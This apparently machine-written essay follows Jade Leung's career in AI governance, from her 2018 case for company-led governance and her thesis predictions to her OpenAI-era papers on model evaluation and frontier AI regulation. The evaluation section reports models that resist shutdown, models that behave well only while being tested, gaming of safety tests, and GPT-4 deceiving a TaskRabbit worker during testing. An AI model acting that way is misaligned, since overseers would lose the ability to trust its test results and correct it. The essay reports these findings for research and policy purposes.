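# Jade Leung's path from academic AI governance to OpenAI and the British government

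## Her career in outline, and her 2018 case that companies should lead

Jade Leung works on AI governance, the public and private norms, processes and institutions that shape how people develop and use artificial intelligence. While a doctoral student at Oxford, she helped found the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), and she was its head of research and partnerships for almost three years. She joined OpenAI as a governance and policy adviser in 2021, according to the news site UKTN (2025), and became its governance lead in June 2022, according to BusinessCloud. In October 2023 she moved to the British government as chief technology officer of the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, and in August 2025 she also became the Prime Minister's AI adviser. She left both full-time posts at the end of September 2026. *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*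 (Cabinet Office, 2026) lists her new roles as vice-chair of the institute, security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, and part-time fellow at Stanford University's Hoover Institution.

GovAI began inside the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre that the philosopher Nick Bostrom ran within Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* describes the institute's mission as studying humanity's big-picture questions, including the worst dangers it faces. The faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024 after nineteen years, according to its closing statement. GovAI continued as an independent organisation.

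In August 2018 GovAI was still a programme under Bostrom and the political scientist Allan Dafoe. Creighton (2018), in *Governing AI*, grouped its research questions into three: how the technology might develop, how states and companies would pursue their own interests in it, and what good governance of it would look like. Leung told Creighton that the projects included work on China's AI strategy, cooperation between firms and governments, models of technology races, and the spread of talent and hardware around the world. Leung's own research on firms and governments grew into a doctoral thesis on who would govern AI. As head of research and partnerships, she also helped choose what the rest of the group worked on. She told Creighton that the group had no near-term policy recommendations robust enough to offer, because too much about the problem was uncertain.

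That caution is a little at odds with a talk she gave the same year at EA Global, the conference of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good. There she argued firmly that companies should lead.

### Three propositions

The transcript appeared the next spring as Leung (2019), *Why Companies Should be Leading on AI Governance*. She began by defining governance as a set of norms, processes and institutions that steers a group of actors towards solving a collective action problem across borders, meaning one in which everyone would gain from cooperating but each has reasons to hold back. For AI, the goal would be something like safe and beneficial development. She conceded that nobody yet knew how safe was safe enough, or how to share the benefits, so she also offered two interim goals, which were to avoid locking in rigid rules early and to include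 enough voices in the discussion.

She then broke governance down into functions: setting rules, creating shared information and benchmarks, obtaining and funding commitments, and checking that people keep them. Much of her argument depends on this step. Only a state can legislate, but a company or charity can write a benchmark or monitor a commitment, so once governance includes all these functions, it is no longer obvious that states should lead.

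Her first proposition was that states are ill-equipped to lead in the formative stages of an AI governance regime. She accepted that they have political legitimacy, the sole power to pass laws, and a mandate to provide public goods that nobody else will pay for. But the problems cross borders, beyond any one state's authority. Legislation treats a technology as fixed, while AI moves fast and sometimes in jumps, so the law goes out of date. Judging an uncertain technology also takes in-house expertise, and governments, she said, "are not the most technology-literate institutions that are around." She expected them either to clamp down early out of fear or to do too little, too late.

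In *The Role of Existing Institutions in AI Strategy*, a workshop at EA Global the same year with Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, Leung also called herself pessimistic about the United Nations and its offshoots, because they assume that states are the actors who matter, leave out large firms and military agencies, and are slow. She made an exception for setting technical standards. When an audience member cited the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, as a success, she replied that states had barely any reason to keep producing the gases it restricts. They had plenty of reason to keep emitting greenhouse gases, and the Kyoto Protocol on climate change did much worse. She thought AI would be harder still. She preferred agreements among a few actors with compatible interests and some way of binding each other.

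Her second proposition is that private AI labs are better placed to lead than states, and possibly than anyone else. They make the breakthroughs, so they learn first where the technology is heading and can adapt rules to it as they go. They also have supply chains, staff and customers worldwide, and long experience of dealing with local, national and international authorities at once.

All of this concerns what labs can do, not whether they would want to do it. Leung told her listeners that they were probably thinking she had "drunk some private sector Kool-Aid." She answered with her third proposition, that labs already have some incentive to lead in the public interest and that outsiders can give them more. Her argument requires only that companies care about profit, not that they are kind.

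She argued that bad regulation costs companies money, and that firms that stay out of the discussion tend to get it. Her examples came from American biotechnology, where companies had faced blanket bans on some products and lost sales to export controls. A firm that sees this coming will try to do what a regulator would want before the regulator acts. If governments regulate in the public interest, the firm ends up serving the public interest too. (This depends on governments doing so, and a firm could equally do the minimum that keeps a regulator away.) She thought public opinion was the stronger force in the case of AI. Google, Amazon and Microsoft had all recently faced anger from the public and their own employees over uses of their AI, and had responded because losing users and staff costs money.

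She also pointed out that companies already govern, though they don't call it that. Her best example was DNA synthesis, where companies make genetic material to order and a customer might order some to do harm. American firms set up their own schemes to screen orders for malicious use. They were well placed to do this for the reasons in her second proposition: they received the orders, had the expertise to assess them, and could start without waiting for a statute. By her account, screening became US policy a couple of years after most of the firms had begun. She wanted companies to lead and the state to follow in AI too.

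DNA screening is a real precedent, but an easy one, because turning away an occasional suspicious customer costs a DNA company little. An AI lab that holds back a powerful model gives up the product itself, perhaps to a competitor, and the screening schemes are not evidence that firms would volunteer to do that. Her other examples have a similar limit. IBM and others did early work on strong encryption that later became the American standard, but strong encryption was something customers wanted to buy. Companies in many industries disclose their carbon footprints, but disclosing emissions is cheaper than cutting them.

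Her last reason, which she applied only to an "aspirationally long-term thinking firm," was that firms need functioning markets and stable societies, so such a company should want to avoid an AI catastrophe as much as anyone.

Leung wanted a regime that companies would lead in its early stages and that would stay "publicly engaged and publicly accountable." She did not claim that companies could govern AI alone. They cannot pass laws, outside groups are often better at checking compliance, and companies' incentives can differ from the public's.

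The questions after the talk focused on accountability. One person asked why anyone should trust companies with the largest problems when they had not fixed biased algorithms. Leung answered that companies solve such problems when enough outside pressure affects their profits, that in this case it apparently had not, and that researchers still disagreed about how to measure fairness. Asked why Google had backed away from selling AI to the government while Microsoft had not, she said that some companies plausibly care about these questions and others "really just don't," and get away with it. Another questioner agreed with the whole talk but worried that labs are not democratic. Leung called this a trade-off, saying one might give up some democratic control for speed and better-designed rules. She added that only a handful of labs mattered critically, so people could lobby their founders almost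 one by one, and that a couple of those founders had been consistent in public about their views. She admitted that this left no recourse if a lab went the wrong way, and said "that's a problem that I haven't figured out how to solve."

The weakest point in her case, which she identified herself, is that her third proposition depends on outside pressure. Public opinion, which she thought the more important kind for AI, influences a company only when it affects its profits, and she granted in the same answer that it sometimes doesn't. The other kind was the prospect of regulation, which would have to come from the same states that her first proposition describes as slow and poorly informed, and a lab that doesn't expect them to act has less reason to get ahead of them.

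### Objections, and a colleague's later view

Readers of the transcript on the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site, raised two kinds of objection. One reader thought she had conceded too much to states. This reader argued that philosophers have had little success showing that governments have a special right to be obeyed, and that a company can earn a legitimate say through its expertise and its customers' free choice.

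The more damaging criticism was that she had caricatured regulation and described industry too favourably. Society and government can set broad principles and leave experts to fill in the detail, rather than write strict rules that technology soon overtakes. A regulator can let a company do as it likes provided it shows that it has taken suitable precautions, or the law can make named senior managers personally responsible. The reader cited British regulators that work this way, and was happy for industry to take a lead as long as governments played a similarly important part.

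This seriously weakens her argument about pace, because a rule requiring companies to show that their technology is safe does not go out of date when the technology changes. It weakens her argument about expertise less, because someone at the regulator still has to judge whether the demonstration is sound, and in 2018 few governments employed people who could do that for advanced AI.

Two to three years after the talk, another reader asked whether people at GovAI still agreed with it. Markus Anderljung, a researcher there, replied with what he called quick takes and warned that others at GovAI might disagree. He now directs its policy and research, according to GovAI's *Markus Anderljung*. He had moved away from the first two propositions. AI policy had become far more prominent since 2018, the European Commission had proposed comprehensive legislation, and people had a better idea of what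 sensible policy would be. Since governments were going to act anyway, he thought it best to steer what they did. He also doubted that it helped to speak of AI governance as one thing with one leader. He thought companies might be best placed to develop standards that later inform legislation, but he would not ask them how to update American antitrust law. On the third proposition, he agreed that companies have some incentives to behave well and that others can strengthen them, but he was not sure that these outweigh companies' other incentives, and he did not think Leung had believed so in 2018 either.

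Anderljung's reasons are mostly about how the world had changed. Leung had limited her claim to the formative stages, so a reader can accept his view and still think she was right when she spoke.

### The podcast of July 2019

Leung had begun to qualify her position well before that. In *On the Governance of AI with Jade Leung* (2019), a podcast from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, she worried that her field was relying too heavily on a few private labs. There was good reason to work with the labs, since they were building the technology, but she suspected that bias also played a part. Labs were nimbler and less messy than governments, and full of familiar people who thought as she and her colleagues did. She said that "putting all our eggs in a couple of very, very limited baskets" this early on was plausibly a poor strategy.

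Meanwhile the field was neglecting existing policy discussions and institutions, partly because dealing with them is slow and frustrating. She called that plausibly a mistake, since those institutions would go ahead without the field's advice. But she was not sure what to recommend instead, because the UN's conversations on AI still seemed to her to contain "a lot of noise and very little signal," much as they had in the 2018 workshop. She now also suspected that some of the field's distaste for such places was unrelated to how useful they were.

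She was also annoyed by the habit of sorting worries about AI into short-term and long-term ones, and proposed sorting them by stakes. She argued that problems likely to grow more serious as AI became more capable deserve attention now, because the norms people settle on early tend to stick and because governing the small version of a problem teaches something about the large one. Her examples were automation, which might go from displacing some workers to making human labour unnecessary, and privacy, which people may trade away, along with other basic values, for efficiency or control. She had no settled opinion on lethal autonomous weapons and said she had not followed the debate closely, but by the same reasoning she saw a decent case for getting involved, because whatever norms states agreed there might shape later agreements on military AI. The test is sensible for choosing among current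 disputes, but it requires guessing which of them will grow, and she mostly gave examples of such guesses rather than a way of making them.

The interviewer, Lucas Perry, pressed her on how to get companies to act. She wanted first to establish a norm that AI developers are responsible for the technology's effects in proportion to their power to shape it. Inside a lab, this would affect how much money goes to safety research and which results the lab publishes. She looked to governments, consumers, and researchers and employees to make companies care. The mere threat of government regulation had often worked in the past, she said. Consumers had changed some industries' environmental practices, but slowly, because many of them have to act together. Researchers and employees might be more efficient, since companies need them. She thought the apparent sincerity of some lab leaders helped, but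 said that depending on founders being good people was "not a very robust strategy." She also asked critics not to dismiss every decent step as "ethics washing," so that companies would gain something by taking one. Public institutions and civil society groups would watch for companies whose actions didn't match their words.

The most concrete idea she discussed was the windfall clause, a voluntary commitment that she had helped to design. A company would promise, before it knew whether it would ever make a fortune from AI, to give away part of any truly enormous profits for the benefit of humanity. In the version that O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) set out in *The Windfall Clause*, a paper with Leung among its authors, the obligation depends on a company's profits as a share of the whole world's output and rises in steps, like an income tax:

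| Profits as a share of world output | Share of profits in that band to give away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

A company that earned $5 trillion in profits in 2060, in a world economy of $268 trillion, would owe about $488 billion for the year. But if it had only a 1% chance today of ever earning that much, the promise would cost it about $650 million in expected present value, roughly 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. The timing matters because a promise like this is cheapest while nobody knows which company will earn such profits.

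O'Keefe and colleagues granted that taxing the windfall might be better overall. They argued for the clause because it needs only the consent of individual firms, not a political majority, and because it could send money across borders, which most taxes do not. As a legal commitment, the clause would provide some of the recourse that Leung could not supply in 2018. But they conceded that a firm might find loopholes or simply break its word, and that the clause probably cannot prevent a firm from breaking its word.

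In the podcast she gave governments more to do than she had in her 2018 talk. They should build working relationships with researchers and companies, which in the United States were "pretty adversarial," and take responsibility for their own lack of expertise, which she had treated in the talk as a reason for others to lead. She feared hasty rules, because in the history she had studied, substantial regulation mostly followed a frightening public failure. But she also wanted governments to track where company policies and industry-wide efforts fell short, and to turn voluntary practice into law there, because it was "not sufficient to have companies governing themselves." She expected states to become much more involved before long. Her intuition in 2019 was that the time for specific policies had not quite come, and that governments' main task was to prepare to make them well when it did.

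## Her Oxford thesis and how its predictions have fared

Leung's expectation that states would soon do more came out of her doctoral research. She submitted her Oxford thesis, *Who will govern artificial intelligence?* (Leung, 2019), in July 2019, the month the podcast appeared. In it, she classed AI among a small number of "strategic general purpose technologies". Like electricity or the computer, such a technology changes many parts of the economy, and it matters enough to national security that governments take a close interest in it. She argued that governments, companies and researchers contend over these technologies in a fairly regular way, so past contests offer some guide to the one over AI.

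That February, in *Who do we want to control human-level AI?*, Leung (2019) had asked a Cambridge audience whether it would rather see the US government, Google, the Chinese government or Baidu get access to human-level AI. She thought that predicting where AI would go required understanding what each of them wanted and could do. She attempted this for the American side in her thesis.

### The model

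Leung gave each of her three actors its own goals. The state wants to grow the economy, strengthen the military and protect the country from harm the technology might do. Firms want profit. Researchers, by whom she meant people at universities and non-profit institutions, want to get on with their research. What each can do depends on money for research and development, the ability to innovate, the law, and public concern. Each of these can help one actor and hold back another. For instance, only the state can change the law, so the law is a resource for the state and a constraint on everyone else. Two actors cooperate when their goals line up and one has what the other lacks, and they clash when their goals diverge and one can get in the other's way.

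The goals stay fixed as the technology matures, but control of the resources shifts. At first the state pays for research too risky for private investors, and academics and government laboratories carry it out. Once products look possible, private investors provide money, firms hire the researchers, and the market becomes international. The armed forces take an interest too. The state then depends on companies for technology it used to pay for, and worries about who else is buying it.

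In the last phase, a few large firms dominate. This phase typically begins with a shock, such as an accident or a case of misuse, which frightens the public and gives the state a reason to legislate. Legislating is also easier by then because there are specific products and companies to regulate.

She built the model from existing scholarship and what she called "general intuition," and refined it as she studied her cases. The cases are therefore a weaker test of the model than if she had fixed it beforehand.

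### Cryptography, and the other two cases

Leung considered seven technologies and chose aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography, which scored highest overall on economic value, importance to security and breadth of use. She studied all three in the United States. Cryptography, the making and breaking of codes, shows the conflicts most clearly.

Until the 1970s the American government had almost no competition in cryptography. Then in 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published public-key cryptography, which lets two strangers exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. Two years later three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a practical version, called RSA. None of the five had ties to the government's code experts, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, was alarmed.

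In 1977 the NSA told the National Science Foundation, which funded much of the public research on cryptography, that federal law gave the NSA exclusive control over such work. An official at the foundation challenged this, and the NSA backed down and offered to review grant proposals instead. That July an NSA employee warned a professional society of engineers that papers at its upcoming conference might break the law, but the conference went ahead. The next year the agency tried to impose secrecy orders on two outsiders' patent applications, and withdrew both after protests.

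The NSA had more success when it asked for cooperation. In the early 1980s, many academics agreed to send it their papers before publication, and it reportedly suggested changes to fewer than 10% of them. But when it demanded that Xerox suppress a paper by Ralph Merkle, one of the company's scientists, Xerox complied, a reviewer leaked the paper online, and the NSA dropped the demand.

The agency's dealings with companies were more mixed. In the 1970s it insisted that IBM cut the key length of a new national encryption standard by more than half, which made the code easier to break. By the early 1980s it realised that private companies could build much of what it needed more cheaply, so it set up a programme to vet their products and help bring them to market. The agency was depending on firms while trying to restrain them, as the model predicts.

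In the 1990s the US government proposed the Clipper chip, which offered strong encryption but let officials obtain the keys. The proposal drew 320 public comments, all but two of them hostile, and researchers at AT&T found a way round the access mechanism. The Justice Department agreed to buy 9,000 devices to start the market, but fewer than 8,000 others were sold. American firms could sell strong encryption at home, but export law limited them to much weaker versions abroad. This did little to keep encryption from foreigners, since a trade association counted 210 products made outside the United States and 288 made inside it.

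In aerospace, by contrast, firms and engineers had little reason to resist the state, because the industry began as a military enterprise and continued to depend on the state as a customer. The public hardly objected to their defence work. In biotechnology, scientists calmed early fears about recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from different organisms, by regulating themselves in the 1970s. The state became much more assertive after the anthrax attacks of 2001. It tried to control the movement of people and materials across borders, and to restrict certain experiments and their publication.

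Leung compared the three histories with the relationships she had expected:

| What the model predicts as a technology matures | Aerospace | Biotechnology | Cryptography |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state depends more on firms' technology | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The state does more to stop firms spreading it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Firms face more backlash for selling to the state | No | No | Yes |
| The state matters less as a supporter of research | Yes | Yes | Yes |
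| The state does more to stop researchers spreading knowledge | No | Yes | Yes |
| Firms matter more as supporters of research | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Researchers clash more with firms over ethics | No | Yes | No |

That is 16 matches out of 21, but the table records whether the state tried to control something, not whether it succeeded. For example, she counted growing conflict between the state and cryptographers as a match, although she found that the law had not constrained the cryptographers much.

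Most of the predictions that failed concern public and ethical objections to what firms do, for which she called her evidence weak. She attributed this to differences between firms. Apple and Google had customers to worry about and publicly resisted requests for data, while telecommunications companies, which the public watches less closely, were more willing to cooperate with the authorities.

### What she predicted for AI

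Leung dated the start of AI's commercial phase to 2013. Private spending already far exceeded public spending. In 2017 Amazon spent $16.1 billion on research and development and Alphabet, Google's parent, spent $13.9 billion, though not all of it went to AI. The US government budgeted $5.3 billion for autonomous and unmanned systems in 2019. But rivalry with China was giving the government a reason to exert more control. In 2018 it tightened its screening of foreign investment and proposed export controls on emerging technologies, with AI prominent among them.

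From this she drew several predictions:

- The law would constrain AI firms more and more, and the state would exert greater control over AI's development and spread. It would use tools such as export controls, though these would have limited effect, particularly on software, and firms and scientists would resist them.
- The state would press firms to serve defence and security. Some would refuse on ethical grounds, but others would sell to it with little friction.
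- Researchers would lose political influence as firms grew richer and the law tightened.

The last of these went against the mood of the time. In 2018 over 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to analyse drone footage, and Google decided not to renew its contract. She thought Google's decision might be an exception. Employees at Amazon and Microsoft had lost similar fights over government contracts that year.

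At GovAI she was also studying how the state might exert this control. Slides by Dafoe (2019) list her with Sophie-Charlotte Fischer, Cullen O'Keefe and Dafoe on a project called "Levers of Influence," about the US government's power over AI companies. She told the Future of Life Institute's podcast that the government might seize patents, control research publications, restrict exports or limit investment. She said the work mattered because history suggested that the state would be involved "much more significantly very soon."

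The thesis gives no probabilities or dates for its predictions, which Leung called "conservative by design." The closest she came to a date was "very soon." Some of the predictions were very safe. She predicted that some firms would sell to the state and others would refuse, which could be wrong only if they all did the same thing, and BAE Systems and Booz Allen Hamilton already had military AI contracts when she wrote. Her prediction of tighter legal control was bolder, since commentators were then asking whether the technology companies had become too big to regulate.

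She also named ways AI might break the pattern. Companies might become too rich to control, tension with China might let the state marshal companies far more effectively than before, or researchers might organise and keep their influence. These caveats are sensible, but together they allow for the opposite of most of what she predicted.

### The record to December 2026

Her clearest success was predicting export controls. In October 2022 the United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China. But she did not foresee how much the controls would centre on hardware. When choosing her cases, she rated microprocessors low on relevance to security, and so left out the technology that now matters most to American export policy on AI.

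She was also right to doubt how well controls would work. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate on 3 December 2026 that he now believed smugglers were moving computers containing the company's chips (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, December 2026). Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), put the best downloadable Chinese model only about three months behind the best publicly available closed models.

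China's shortage of computing power is much larger. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimated that one of the country's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest. The controls may account for part of that gap, but Chinese developers are not far from the frontier despite it.

The evidence on domestic law is less clear. The Next Web reported in August 2026, in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, that since 2 August the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers let a state-like body constrain AI firms, but they only loosely test Leung's model, because all her cases concern a leading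 power and its own industry, while the European rules apply to mostly American companies.

In the United States, California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that inadequate safeguards had allowed its AI agents to attack another company (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, November 2026). The White House has taken a softer approach. Under a voluntary accord signed with the president in September, six companies have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, Reuters, December 2026). That is more state involvement than in 2019, but it looks more like the company-led regime in Leung's 2018 talk than the legal constraint she predicted in her thesis.

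The podcast forecast was therefore right about the direction. The American chip controls came a little over three years after it, and the European enforcement powers came after seven years, which is hard to call "very soon."

Her prediction about defence has proved more accurate than her reasons for it. She expected the firms willing to sell to the military to be mainly those with little public profile and a history of military contracts. But in July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which are among the best-known AI developers.

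Anthropic later asked for assurances that the military would not use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers it considers a danger to security. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026) that a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one in September 2026. Another federal court had found that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explained in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026).

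This is strong evidence that the state presses firms to serve defence, and it shows the courts limiting how far the state can go. It fits her division of firms less well. When Google left Project Maven, the Pentagon could turn to other contractors. Anthropic was willing to sell for all but two uses, and the state still moved against it.

Her prediction about researchers is the hardest to judge, partly because the researchers in her model work at universities and non-profits, while much of her evidence on AI concerns company employees. For employees, events have mostly matched her prediction. Google promised not to build AI weapons after the Maven protests, but removed that promise from its principles in February 2025.

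In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety, according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). OpenAI said the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The dismissals show how much power an employer has over the researchers it pays, though three contested cases are weak evidence about a whole profession.

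AI researchers have gained influence by joining governments, as Leung did. This fits poorly with her model, in which the state's own technical ability declines as a technology matures.

She had also expected the state to restrict research directly, perhaps through softer means such as review before publication. Something close to this happened in December 2026, when the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research, according to a New York Times report that Digg (December 2026) summarised in *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*. The companies' AI models had found weaknesses in some of the codes that protect the internet.

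The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) said that the companies had told the government first and were withholding their methods. It did not announce a pause. The arrangement resembles the voluntary reviews of the early 1980s, but the agency now has to persuade two companies rather than a scattered group of academics, which should make its task easier.

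### Why she could predict state control and still want companies to lead

Her predictions about what states would do as the technology matured do not contradict the advice in her 2018 talk about who should act in the early stages of governance. Because she expected states to step in late, she had good reason to want others to start without them. She also did not predict that states would govern well. In her model, they act for their own security and growth as well as to prevent harm. Export controls serve one country's advantage over another, which is quite different from the cross-border cooperation she wanted.

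Her historical work strengthens the weakest point of the talk, because it gave her grounds for telling companies that regulation was coming. But if the regulation they expect is mostly about keeping technology from rivals, they can prepare for it by guarding their secrets better, without making their products any safer for the public.

Her prediction about researchers is harder to reconcile with her advice. In the podcast she looked to researchers and employees to put pressure on companies, but in the thesis she predicted that researchers' influence would shrink. If she was right, companies would lead with less pressure from their employees, and their good behaviour would depend more on customers and on governments, which she had thought too slow to lead.

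## At OpenAI, 2021 to 2023

In 2021 Leung became an adviser to OpenAI, one of the companies that she had wanted to lead. She later led its governance team, which worked on safety standards, international cooperation and regulation. She does not seem to have explained publicly why she joined. A biography from her time as an adviser, *Jade Leung*, on the website of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, also lists her as a partner at the investment firm Apollo Projects and an adviser to several startups.

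She described her governance work in Monk's *A chat with... Dr Jade Leung*, an interview the New Zealand publisher Stuff ran on 26 November 2022, days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. OpenAI's goal was to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking. Her team had to work out how to do this safely, democratically and in a way that benefited most people rather than a small minority. She said nobody knew whose values such a system should follow. She expected AI to automate office work before manual work, which could increase inequality, and she worried about its use in weapons and military strategy. But she spent most of her time thinking about systems that might rival humans in intelligence, and she saw no particular reason people couldn't build them.

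Leung hoped people would be "as cautious as we can be" in developing and releasing AI, and would keep track of how much control they were handing over to it. Neither Monk nor Leung discussed how a company could stay that cautious with competitors close behind.

Some people concerned with AI safety thought the labs themselves were the problem. *Slowing down AI progress is an underexplored alignment*, a post on the EA Forum, quotes the commentator Kerry Vaughan, who called labs such as OpenAI and DeepMind "THE CAUSE of the fundamental problem the AI Safety field faces." Vaughan did not mention Leung, and was criticising people who work on the obstacles to building AGI, which a governance team does not do. Still, a governance team can make a lab look more responsible than it is, so the purpose of Leung's work there matters. The main public evidence of it is two papers from 2023 that GovAI lists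 among her featured publications.

### Testing what a model can do and what it tends to do

In February 2023 Leung helped organise a one-day workshop on testing AI models for dangerous abilities. That May she was one of 21 authors of a paper on the subject, along with people from Google DeepMind, Anthropic, universities and non-profits. The paper, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), deals with harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or political disruption as serious as a war between states.

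They distinguished two kinds of test. A dangerous-capability evaluation measures what a model can do, such as whether it can break into computer systems, give usable instructions for making a biological weapon, or earn money and spend it on running copies of itself. An alignment evaluation measures what a model tends to do, such as whether it pursues goals nobody gave it or resists shutdown.

The results of the capability tests determine how strong the evidence of alignment must be. "Model evaluation for extreme risks" proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming it was misused or badly aligned. To release such a model, a developer would need very strong controls against misuse and very strong evidence that the model behaves as intended. That evidence is hard to get, because a model may say in a test that it doesn't object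 to being shut down, which shows little about what it would do with a real chance to prevent it. The model may also recognise the test and behave well only while it lasts.

"Model evaluation for extreme risks" proposed that test results should affect decisions at every stage. Before a large training run, developers would look for early warnings in smaller models, and they would keep testing at intervals during the run. If a result was bad enough, they would pause, change the training method or settle for a weaker model. They would release the model gradually as evidence of its safety built up, and test it again after updates that might make it riskier. Even use inside the company, for instance as a coding assistant for its researchers, might require testing first. Dangerous models would also need better security to guard against theft and against the model exploiting flaws in the system it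 runs on. Developers would share worrying results with regulators, outside researchers and each other.

Few such tests existed yet. Before the wider release of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, the non-profit Alignment Research Center had tested whether the models could spread by themselves. In the GPT-4 test, the center had the model write deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a website where people hire others for odd jobs. Google DeepMind was studying manipulation with a game in which a model tries to get an unsuspecting person to say a particular word.

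Shevlane and colleagues warned that developers could train models to pass the tests without making the models any safer, much as Volkswagen had cheated on emissions tests, so they suggested keeping some tests private. They also warned that if a company learned from shared results that it was behind, it might neglect safety to catch up.

The authors advised developers not to promise customers or investors firm release dates. This would make it easier to delay a model, though the commercial pressure to release it would remain. They also suggested that governments require outside audits of highly capable models and make clear that companies should not release models that pose extreme risks.

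### The case for regulating frontier AI

The second paper, from July 2023, was mainly about what governments should do. Leung was one of its 24 authors and had a larger part in it. A note on authorship lists her, Anderljung and O'Keefe as the three who contributed significantly to the writing and research and to setting the paper's direction.

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, used "frontier AI" for highly capable general models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety severely. They did not think that any model then in use had such abilities, but thought regulators should assume that the next generation might. They gave three reasons why these models are hard to regulate:

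- Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly. Larger models had suddenly become better at particular tasks, such as some kinds of arithmetic. Users had also found new abilities after release, in one case simply by telling models to reason step by step.
- It is hard to release a model safely. People kept finding ways round the safeguards, and a developer often cannot tell a harmful use from a harmless one. The same writing skill can help a company's communications staff or a propagandist.
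- Models spread quickly. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars, but running one cost far less, so many more people could misuse a model than could build one. When Meta gave approved researchers access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, people posted copies online within a week.

For these reasons the authors thought that regulating how particular industries use AI was not enough. A rule for hospitals or power stations does little to stop a criminal with a stolen model.

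They proposed three building blocks for regulation. The first was a process for setting safety standards, in which companies would try out practices with academics and civil society, and governments could later turn the results into law. The second was a way for regulators to see what developers were doing, through disclosure rules, audits and whistleblower protection. The third was a set of ways to make companies comply, ranging from voluntary certification to an authority that could fine companies or shut them out of the market, to licensing.

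A licence to release a model would work somewhat like the approval of a new drug, in that the developer would first have to show that it met the safety standards. The authors also considered requiring a licence to develop a model at all, since someone might steal it before release and companies often use models internally first. They pointed out that the United States already requires special certificates for experimental aircraft, and makes most people who handle certain dangerous germs register and accept inspections. But they thought licensing was justified only for the riskiest AI and could be excessive for the models of 2023. They suggested a rough test for future models, which was to cover those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, perhaps more than any developer had yet used. They noted that this threshold would become less reliable as developers learned to get more out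 of the same computing power.

The 2023 paper called self-regulation "an important first step" but considered it unlikely to protect the public sufficiently, and said that "government intervention will be needed." This partly matches what Leung had wanted in 2018, when she thought companies should start and the state should follow. But she had then treated governments' lack of expertise as a reason for others to lead. The paper shares her old worries about hasty rules and poorly informed regulators, but concludes instead that governments should hire experts and start building the system now. A licence that a regulator can withdraw would also provide some recourse against a lab that goes the wrong way. The paper is closer to her 2019 podcast, where she had already said that companies governing themselves was not sufficient, and differs from it mainly in timing.

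A paper with 24 authors is weaker evidence of Leung's opinions than a talk she gave alone. The authors stated that being listed did not imply agreement with every claim, and they disagreed about how to define frontier AI. One of them, answering critics in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a thread on the discussion site LessWrong, said that having many co-authors on a contentious subject often leads to weaker recommendations. Leung may have wanted either more or less than the paper proposes. OpenAI also published the paper on its website, as *Frontier AI regulation* (2023), so the contents were at least acceptable to her employer.

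### The dispute over licensing

The same author thought the paper's main value lay in its broad coalition, because people might suspect ulterior motives if industry called loudly for regulation. That suspicion arose anyway. Four days after OpenAI posted the paper, Jeremy Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, pointed out that many of its authors had connections to OpenAI, Google or organisations that those companies' investors fund. Howard, an AI researcher and a founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, had begun the essay as a review meant to find the paper's weaknesses, and he thanked Leung and Anderljung for agreeing to the review and giving him early versions.

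Howard argued that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model, like a computer or a pen, will never do harm. If regulators demand such a guarantee, a developer can only keep the model to itself and offer the public a restricted service, such as a chatbot. The few companies with full access would then have a great advantage over everyone else, including the governments trying to regulate them. Licensing would make this worse, because newcomers would need permission to compete, and the licensing board would become so powerful that companies would try to capture it.

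He also did not think the restrictions would hold. A model is only a set of numbers, which people can copy or steal, and many large organisations could afford the roughly $100 million needed to train their own. He thought the rules would be mostly unnecessary if AI was only moderately powerful, and that concentrating control of it would be most dangerous if it became extremely powerful, as the paper warned it might. He preferred to regulate risky uses, hold people liable for harm, require disclosure when anyone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure, and support open models that anyone can study and use.

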